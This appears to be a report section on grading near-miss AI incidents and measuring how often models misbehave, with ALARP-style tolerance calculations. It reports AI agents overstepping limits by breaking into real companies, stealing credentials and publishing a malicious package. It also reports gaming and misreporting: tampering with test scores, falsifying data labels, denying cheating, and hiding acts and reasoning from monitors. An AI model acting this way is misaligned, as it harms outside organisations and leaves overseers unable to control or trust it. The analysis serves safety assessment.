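The agents' actions inside OpenAI are at least as relevant to ML R&D. Between 13 and 19 July, they got into the company's networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The cluster supported the virtual machines in which models carry out their tasks.

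OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models broke into three organisations across six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

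Anthropic considers the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious. The model took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

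The malicious package had the greatest potential to spread, because it could harm anyone who installed it. The public registry's automatic security checks removed it. The research model limited the harm in its case by stopping. Opus 4.7 did not stop, and the damage it did was limited mainly because its task was narrow. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of this behaviour.

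Detection was slow. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The delay makes the harm harder to reverse, since stolen credentials remain useful until someone changes them.

The Gemini incident happened in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password to enter the systems of a company with the same name as the test's fictional target. Gemini entered two other companies' systems with credentials it found in public repositories. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), and Google told reporters that none of the companies had been harmed.

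Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* The possible harm is hard to grade because Google has not identified the companies or said what their systems contained. At a minimum, a model that kept going could have copied or changed whatever the passwords protected, as Opus 4.7 showed at another company. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because the test was supposed to have no internet access. The barrier around the model had failed, and the model's own behaviour prevented further damage.

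### How to grade a near miss

The Gemini incident had a minor outcome, but it could have been worse because containment failed and a capable model got into three companies. People disagree about whether to judge severity by what happened or by what could have happened, and the choice can change what a developer does next.

The argument for judging severity by outcomes is that investigators can measure them. They can count servers, files and repair bills, but can only speculate about what might have happened. OpenAI used a practical scale of this kind when it reviewed its models' activity in July. It distinguished among the compromise of a whole platform (as at Hugging Face), the use of individual accounts, and the use of ordinary public services. The scale measures how much access the agents gained, so two investigators with the same logs should reach the same grade.

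But grading by outcome underrates events that did little harm only by luck, and OpenAI's early warnings show how much harm can follow. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service, the worst outcome of any of these warnings. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

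Grading by potential avoids this mistake. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. But potential has no natural limit. A grader with enough imagination could find a way for any agent that can write code and reach the internet to contribute to a catastrophe. If every event gets the top grade, the grades don't help anyone decide which safeguards to strengthen first.

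California combines the two approaches in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. Most of the definition requires death, injury or actual catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents come close to meeting this part of the definition, because they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated. Whether they meet it is arguable, since Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

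An assessor can narrow the gap between outcome and potential by writing down each condition that would have to hold for the event to lead to the feared harm. Take the agents' access to OpenAI's research cluster, and suppose the feared harm is that OpenAI approves a dangerous model because agents have corrupted its safety tests:

1. Agents gain control of research systems. This happened.
2. Those systems allow them to change another model's test results. This is uncertain, because running the machines that models work in is not the same as controlling their scores.
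3. The agents try to make such a change. They did try to tamper with the scoring of their own tests, which is a related but different aim.
4. Nobody notices in time. OpenAI raised the alarm on the day the agents gained administrator access, but they had been working towards it for six days.
5. Staff rely on the corrupted result. This did not happen, and a second, independent test would make it less likely.

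Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the assessor can multiply them. In an invented example, one assessor puts conditions 2 to 5 at 1 in 2, 1 in 50, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the break-in leads to the feared harm. A colleague who differs only on condition 3, putting it at 1 in 5, gets 1 in 100. Their disagreement about severity is therefore about how readily the agents would tamper with another model's tests, and further testing could help to settle that.

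According to The Decoder, METR's investigators propose asking in future inquiries whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in different circumstances. The answer would replace part of the guesswork about potential severity with a finding about the model.

The conditions also help to separate luck from protection. A barrier should lower the grade only if it would be there next time and someone has tested it, which rules out a run that happens to end early. Hugging Face's security team and the package registry's automatic checks were real protection, but they belonged to outsiders. If a model quietly sabotages research inside its own developer, there may be no outside victim to notice. The limited damage in these incidents is therefore weak evidence that internal sabotage would be equally limited.

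Every extra condition lowers the final figure, so an assessor who wants a reassuring answer can get one by splitting one step into three and underestimating the probability of each. A single list also covers only one path to harm, and agents with access to a research cluster could cause harm in other ways, such as stealing credentials or deleting data. The assessor should write out several paths and ask someone who did not help write them to look for missing ones. Where there is no evidence about how likely a condition is, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

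## Measuring what a model tends to do

How a near miss is graded often depends mainly on the model's propensity to take the next harmful step. Google DeepMind considers propensities starting with risk identification, the first of its five steps, but its framework does not prescribe a way to measure them.

### What a propensity claim must state

A claim about propensity should state the behaviour, the conditions, the rate and the uncertainty. "The model is honest" states none of these. A better example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17% on that task. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that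 fit the result) is about 0.10% to 0.27%.

Small changes in the conditions can greatly change how a model behaves. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. A claim that Astra falsifies data 0.17% of the time would therefore be accurate only for the prompt without that explanation.

The number of runs matters too. Apollo ran the same task only 100 times on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, which falsified labels in 36 of them. The true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, but even the low end is far worse than Astra's rate. A hundred runs would have been too few for Astra, because at a rate of 0.17%, testers would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

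A rate also needs a unit, such as a run, a task or an hour of work. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a 1% rate per run would cover far more work there than in a short chat.

A behaviour should be defined clearly enough that two graders can agree on whether it occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A grader who counted only prohibited actions could get lower figures from the same records.

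The conditions include the model version, its tools and instructions, how long it may reason, which safeguards are on, and whether anyone told it to do the thing in question. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had instructed them to attack it, so the result measures capability and doesn't show how often either model would attack a network without being asked. If that rate were measured on the older version, it might not apply to the newer one.

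### Provoked behaviour and ordinary use

Testers of AI models often construct scenarios that give a model an incentive to misbehave, because rare behaviour might otherwise take years to appear. Someone might similarly reach for a dog's bowl to find out whether it guards its food, rather than watch it for months.

OpenAI measured Astra's tendencies in several ways before releasing it. One test began just after an automatic reviewer had refused to let the model run a command. In another, the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. A third gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that it had no permission to attack. OpenAI also replayed ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, which gives a rough idea of how the model would behave without provocation.

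| What OpenAI measured | Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round the automatic reviewer's refusal | Provoked | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for another way past a warning or barrier | Provoked | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the planted target | Provoked | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | Provoked | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receives a flag for serious misbehaviour (severity 3 or above) | Replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

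The first four rates are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they do not predict how often employees or customers will see the behaviour, because OpenAI chose difficult situations and switched off the system-level safeguards that might have stopped the model. Many of the barriers in the second test were also low-stakes. Multiplying 19% by the number of tasks in a deployment would therefore give a meaningless total.

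For the replays, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from staff using Codex, its coding tool, and had each model redo the final turn of each conversation. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, and Sol 73 times.

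At a rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Some of these could be false alarms, and the monitor could miss other cases. In one flagged case directly relevant to research work, a user asked for an emergency change, and Astra altered a safeguard that would have prevented the unreviewed code from going live. Although Astra improved on Sol overall, it received more flags for searching for credentials.

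Replayed tasks cover only the kinds of work that staff have already given to models, so they are weak evidence about a new use, such as letting a model run a month of experiments. Each replay also starts near the end of a conversation, so it could miss behaviour that develops over many steps.

### AISI's two results

In August 2026, the UK institute AISI published its *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity test that went wrong in late July. AISI had run a challenge 122 times across seven models, which were supposed to attack only a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its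 maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Dividing actions by runs would give 16%, which overstates the share of runs affected because some runs contained several actions. The rate also differed widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

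Mythos 5's nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This mistake does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

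OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how agents could use the open internet. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. The result is good evidence that the behaviour can happen, but it does not reliably indicate how often it would happen in a deployment.

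AISI then built a simulation to look for similar behaviour and published the results on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time the models could not reach any real system. OpenAI says that in the scenarios the tasks were difficult, previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

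OpenAI's early September report gives another figure from AISI's testing of Astra: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may reflect different scenarios, settings or definitions of a completed attack, so neither should be cited as Astra's rate without its test conditions. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs).

Astra's test result does not mean that it would attack someone in three of every ten customer sessions, because few customers give a model a nearly impossible hacking task and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. High-risk internal deployment is closer to the test conditions, because agents doing research may have hard tasks, broad access and fewer filters. AISI warns that capable agents in internal research or privileged settings could do harm by acting beyond their authority.

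Explicit limits on a task are worth writing because they cut the rate about thirtyfold in AISI's tests, but they are not enough, since two cases remained. AISI suggests that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary. A request for permission helps only if a person answers it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

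AISI's result also conflicts with OpenAI's broad finding that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Both organisations' tests combined a hard hacking task with a target outside the task's scope. In OpenAI's test, where the target was planted, Sol attacked it in more than half of the runs and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. An overall judgement that one model is better aligned is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often a model shows the behaviour that matters in the proposed deployment.

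### Audits, logs and training runs

Constructed scenarios reveal only behaviour that someone thought to test for. An alignment audit searches more widely, usually by having people and other AI models probe a model in many situations before its release. It can find a problem that nobody specifically predicted, but only if the auditors create the right kind of situation.

Anthropic learned this from the break-ins it disclosed in July. In a later assessment, it found two tendencies: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both, but its audits had not revealed how severe the problem was because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

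When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem, so a shortage of runs does not explain why the earlier audits failed. Thousands more runs of the same tests might not have helped. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better in the replications but still misbehaved in about 30% of cases.

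Logs of internal use and testing record what models have actually done, including things that no tester imagined, but someone has to find the bad behaviour among a huge number of ordinary entries. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed some runs that had internet access, and those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed more closely. The review found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but much less so about sabotage of research, because a model that weakened a test inside a closed system might leave no sign of internet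 access, and the initial scan could discard the record.

A monitor that reads logs can also be misled by a model's own explanation. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Few flags in a company's logs may therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor is easy to mislead.

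An incident log also records only one of the ways events could have gone. To see others, Anthropic used resampling, repeatedly restarting the model from a chosen point in the log and watching what it did next. The internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident but continued it in most of the resampled runs, so stopping may have been luck. An assessor who gave the model credit for stopping would be relying on one favourable run.

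Researchers can also change the evidence a model sees before they restart it. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore help as a safeguard for Opus 4.7 but would be a poor defence against Mythos 5.

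Reviewing training runs can show whether a tendency is growing while there is still time to correct it. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of RL training, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the bias on a separate test, but Anthropic could not definitively identify its cause.

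Training records are less useful for predicting how often a behavior will occur in deployment, because the tasks are different and the model keeps changing during training. A rate measured halfway through training may not apply to the deployed model. The records are best for following a trend, provided testers use the same tasks and grader throughout.

### What a clean result can show

Testers often see no misbehaviour at all, and it is tempting to report the rate as zero. Simple arithmetic gives a more careful answer.

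Suppose the chance of misbehaviour in each test is p and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

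After 3,000 tests with no misbehavior, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misbehavior rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But a model that misbehaves once in every thousand uses would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If people used that model ten million times, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. To lower the limit to one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million clean tests. Whether they need that many depends on how severe each event would be.

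The same calculation applies to OpenAI's replayed tasks. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000. Ten million similar tasks could still include about 550 severity 4 actions.

The evidence is much thinner for the five models that behaved well in AISI's July test. Their 44 runs together give a limit of nearly 7%, but that comes from treating five different models as one. Each model had only about nine runs on average. The 3/n shortcut gives a slightly high limit for so few runs, but the exact limit for nine clean runs is still 28%, so a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time could have passed.

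The rule of three assumes that each test provides new information, but related tests provide less. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, they have effectively run 30 tests instead of 3,000, and the limit is 10% instead of 0.1%.

Repeated runs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely runs of the same scenario resemble each other. With 100 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent ones, which raises the limit to about 1.1%. If every run is clean, the results contain no information about ρ, so the assessor has to estimate it from similar tests in which some runs failed. Adding new scenarios is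 often better than running the old ones more times.

Imperfect grading also weakens the bound. If a monitor catches only half of all misbehaviour, 3,000 tests with no detected misbehaviour give the same bound as 1,500 perfectly graded ones, so the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The general formula is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of tests and d is the share of misbehaviour that the grader catches.

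The limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, no matter how many tests there are. If the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, the conclusion about deployment can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better during tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than its rate in use. The error can be much larger than you would expect from the level of awareness.

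Suppose testers run 1,000 tests, of which 100 offer a real opportunity for harm. If the model recognised none of those 100 as tests, it would misbehave in 20. But those 100 also look the most artificial, so the model recognises 90 of them and behaves well in all 90. The testers see about two bad runs instead of 20. The model recognises only 9% of all the tests, so correcting for that percentage would barely change the result.

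This problem predates the current models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. A year later, OpenAI reported that Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests and cannot be read as a single trend, but awareness is common enough to distort results.

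Apollo had only three days for testing, and it did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. The 17 false labels in 10,000 runs therefore give a precise rate for that test but are weak evidence of how the model would behave in real research.

A model's awareness that it is in a simulation can also make a measured rate too high. The model might act recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% rate is much less worrying.

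A model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic first concluded that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later decided that the models' written statements alone did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. A model's statement that "this is only a test" is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well outside a test.

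One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. None of the models could reliably tell the test records from those of real deployments. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research.

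This is some of the most relevant evidence for ML R&D, because it concerns the kind of work that Google worries about. Souly and colleagues discuss evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios as weaknesses. A model that does not sabotage a coding task might still give misleading advice about which experiment to run. AISI later ran the same tests on Astra and again found no unprompted sabotage. An assessor could reasonably give these results weight for similar coding work, but they do not prove that a model will behave well in every research role.

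Replaying real tasks is another way to reduce the signs of a test. When OpenAI had a model compare Astra's replayed work with the original record, the model picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where perfect realism would give about 50%. Astra still expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. On tasks where neither model expressed any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes the comparison between the models more credible, but it does not show that either model's rate of serious flags would be the same in real use.

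Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is easy but unreliable. Axios reports that models in AISI's tests often did not admit to cheating. Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements might differ from its internal state.

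Most of these checks depend on the model writing down its suspicion that it is being tested. Excluding the runs where it does so still leaves those where it suspects a test but doesn't mention it. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. If a later model mentions tests less often, an assessor will need other evidence to tell whether it recognises fewer tests or just writes about them less.

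## Setting how strong the safeguards must be

Google DeepMind's rule calls for stronger mitigations when a model's propensity is higher and allows weaker ones when it is lower. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a similar practice, in which models with stronger behavioural alignment might need fewer access restrictions. Neither organisation specifies how much stronger or weaker the safeguards should be.

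A simple formula can supply an amount:

expected severe events a year = uses × propensity × chance that the act leads to severe harm × miss rate

Uses are the tasks the model receives in a year, and propensity is the rate of harmful acts per task. The third factor is the chance that such an act would cause severe harm if no safeguard stopped it. The miss rate is the share of harmful acts that the safeguards fail to stop. An assessor can estimate the third factor by listing the conditions that severe harm would require, leaving out the condition that nobody notices in time, because the miss rate already covers it.

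The company then has to choose a tolerance, the number of severe events it will accept a year. Dividing the tolerance by the first three factors gives the highest miss rate it can allow.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model receives ten million tasks a year and does something harmful in one of every thousand. It would then commit 10,000 harmful acts a year. If one in 10,000 of those acts would lead to severe harm without safeguards, the model would cause one severe event a year on average. A company that tolerates 0.01 severe events a year, or one a century, needs safeguards that miss at most 1% of harmful acts.

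| Case | Propensity | Severe events a year without safeguards | Tolerance (events a year) | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Tenfold lower propensity | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Tenfold stricter tolerance, for a worse harm | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The second row illustrates Google's rule with numbers: a tenfold lower propensity allows a tenfold higher miss rate. In the third row, severity changes the result by changing the tolerance, because a company should accept fewer events if each does more damage.

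The formula also shows that the size of a deployment doesn't by itself determine how strong the safeguards must be. Without any safeguards, a trial with 100,000 tasks a year would produce only 0.01 severe events a year, which already meets the tolerance in the starting case. But if the trial lets the model work on the training of its successor, where one harmful act in 100 would lead to severe harm, the expected number rises to one a year. That is the same as for the large deployment without safeguards, so the small trial needs equally strong ones.

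If testers measured the propensity after alignment training, the miss rate should cover only the other safeguards, so that the training does not count twice. If the tests found no misbehaviour, the assessor should enter the upper limit on its rate instead of zero.

### When propensity and safeguard failure are linked

The formula multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. But safeguards are likely to catch what a model does openly more often than what it hides.

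Suppose the model in the starting case conceals a tenth of its harmful acts, and the safeguards miss half of the concealed acts and 1% of the unconcealed ones. The overall miss rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%, about six times the limit, so the company should expect a severe event about every 17 years instead of every hundred. Better detection of unconcealed acts would hardly help, because the concealed acts alone contribute 5 percentage points. A tester who tried the safeguards only on unconcealed acts would measure a miss rate of 1% and approve the deployment.

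The link exists partly because a model that understands its surroundings well enough to get around a restriction may also understand what the monitor looks for. A second reason is that the monitor can share the model's mistakes, especially if it is a copy of the model or relies on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in for this second reason.

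Concealed acts may also be more likely to lead to severe harm, since a model has more reason to hide a serious act than a trivial one. If concealed acts in the example were ten times as likely as open ones to lead to severe harm, they would account for just over half of the potential severe events. The safeguards would then miss about 27% of those events, while still missing only 5.9% of harmful acts. An assessor with enough data should therefore apply the formula separately to open and concealed acts and add the results.

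Training can strengthen the link. Suppose a developer trains the model against behaviour that its monitor catches, and this halves the propensity to 0.0005 by removing open acts but not concealed ones. Google's rule suggests the safeguards can now be weaker, and the formula would raise the highest allowed miss rate from 1% to 2%. But concealed acts now make up a fifth of the total, so the actual miss rate rises from 5.9% to 10.8%, and the number of harmful acts that get through falls by only 8%. Before relaxing any safeguard, an assessor should therefore find out which acts became rarer.

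Adding a second monitor may also achieve less than it appears to. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful acts will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 5% if the second misses half of what the first misses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, because parts that work alone can create new weaknesses in combination. For ML R&D, these tests should include a red team that tries to hide what it is doing, preferably with the model's help.

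### How older industries decide

The tolerance cannot be derived from the formula, and Google does not publish one. The same problem has existed for much longer in mines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and British law has a well-known answer.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse a safety measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

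Safety engineers call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that the process is "not one of balancing the costs and benefits of measures". HSE considers £1 million obviously too much to spend on preventing five workers from bruising their knees, but obviously reasonable to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

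Cases between these extremes need a figure for "gross", but HSE has never had a simple one. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit. The factor should increase with the risk, but HSE conceded it was unclear how. The guide valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

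In the invented example, suppose each severe event would kill 100 people and a better monitor would cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. The monitor would prevent 0.009 events a year, or 0.9 deaths, which is worth about £1.5 million at HSE's 2008 value. A plain comparison of costs and benefits would justify the monitor only if it cost less than that each year. With a factor of ten, the company would have to pay up to about £15 million a year, even though a miss rate of 1% already met its tolerance.

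ALARP applies between two limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE considers risks above these levels unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and yearly risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It describes all these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case because most British industries keep risks well below them.

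HSE's practice of publishing such limits resulted from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

These limits protect each person, but they do not show how likely an accident is to kill many people at once. HSE therefore proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

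HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so it cannot settle what an AI company should accept. It is still a useful comparison, because California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at almost the same number of deaths. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is 0.0002 events a year, so a tolerance of one such event a century would be fifty times laxer than the limit for a chemical plant. Applying HSE's limit to AI would reduce the highest allowable miss rate in the example from 1% to 0.02%. To support that figure with tests alone, the company would have to stop about 15,000 harmful acts in a row.

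### Whether larger accidents should be much rarer

Safety engineers extend a limit like HSE's to accidents of other sizes with an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. A criterion line on the graph marks the highest acceptable frequency for each N. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines such a line partly by C, its value at one death, and α, its slope. The acceptable frequency for N or more deaths is C divided by N to the power α.

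With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2 they must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch criterion for industrial installations uses a slope of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000, according to *Flood risk evaluation*, another textbook chapter. HSE's guide for chemical sites extends the British limit with a slope of 1. The two lines give very different results:

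| Deaths in one accident | British limit, slope 1 (highest yearly frequency) | Dutch limit, slope 2 (highest yearly frequency) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The argument for the steeper slope is that the public is especially averse to large disasters. But a hundred accidents with one death each kill as many people as one accident with a hundred deaths, so a regulator that focuses on large accidents may save fewer lives. According to HSE's guide, researchers had questioned building this aversion into the mathematics, and HSE prefers to guide decisions by the expected number of deaths.

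For ML R&D, the fact that some harm can't be undone is a better reason than public aversion to be strict about the worst events. A company can learn from a hundred small failures and fix their causes, but it may be unable to reverse the theft of a model that can automate research. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper about autonomous robots, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while fairly frequent failures may be tolerable if people can contain and easily repair them. An assessor could therefore use a slope of 1 for repairable harm and set a much stricter tolerance for irreparable harm.

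### What Google's balance leaves open

Google DeepMind wants mitigations to be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This expected impact resembles what the formula calculates, but Google DeepMind sets no limit on the risk and doesn't specify how much weight safety should get relative to innovation.

Without a limit on acceptable risk, a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk. This matters at automation level 1 because a model that replaces whole research teams could be worth an enormous amount to Google. HSE would first ask whether the risk was too high to accept at all, and only then compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

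The missing weight also affects ordinary decisions. In the example, a company could set the most it would pay for the better monitor at £1.5 million or at £15 million, and describe either limit as balancing safety with innovation. Under ALARP, it would have to buy the monitor unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

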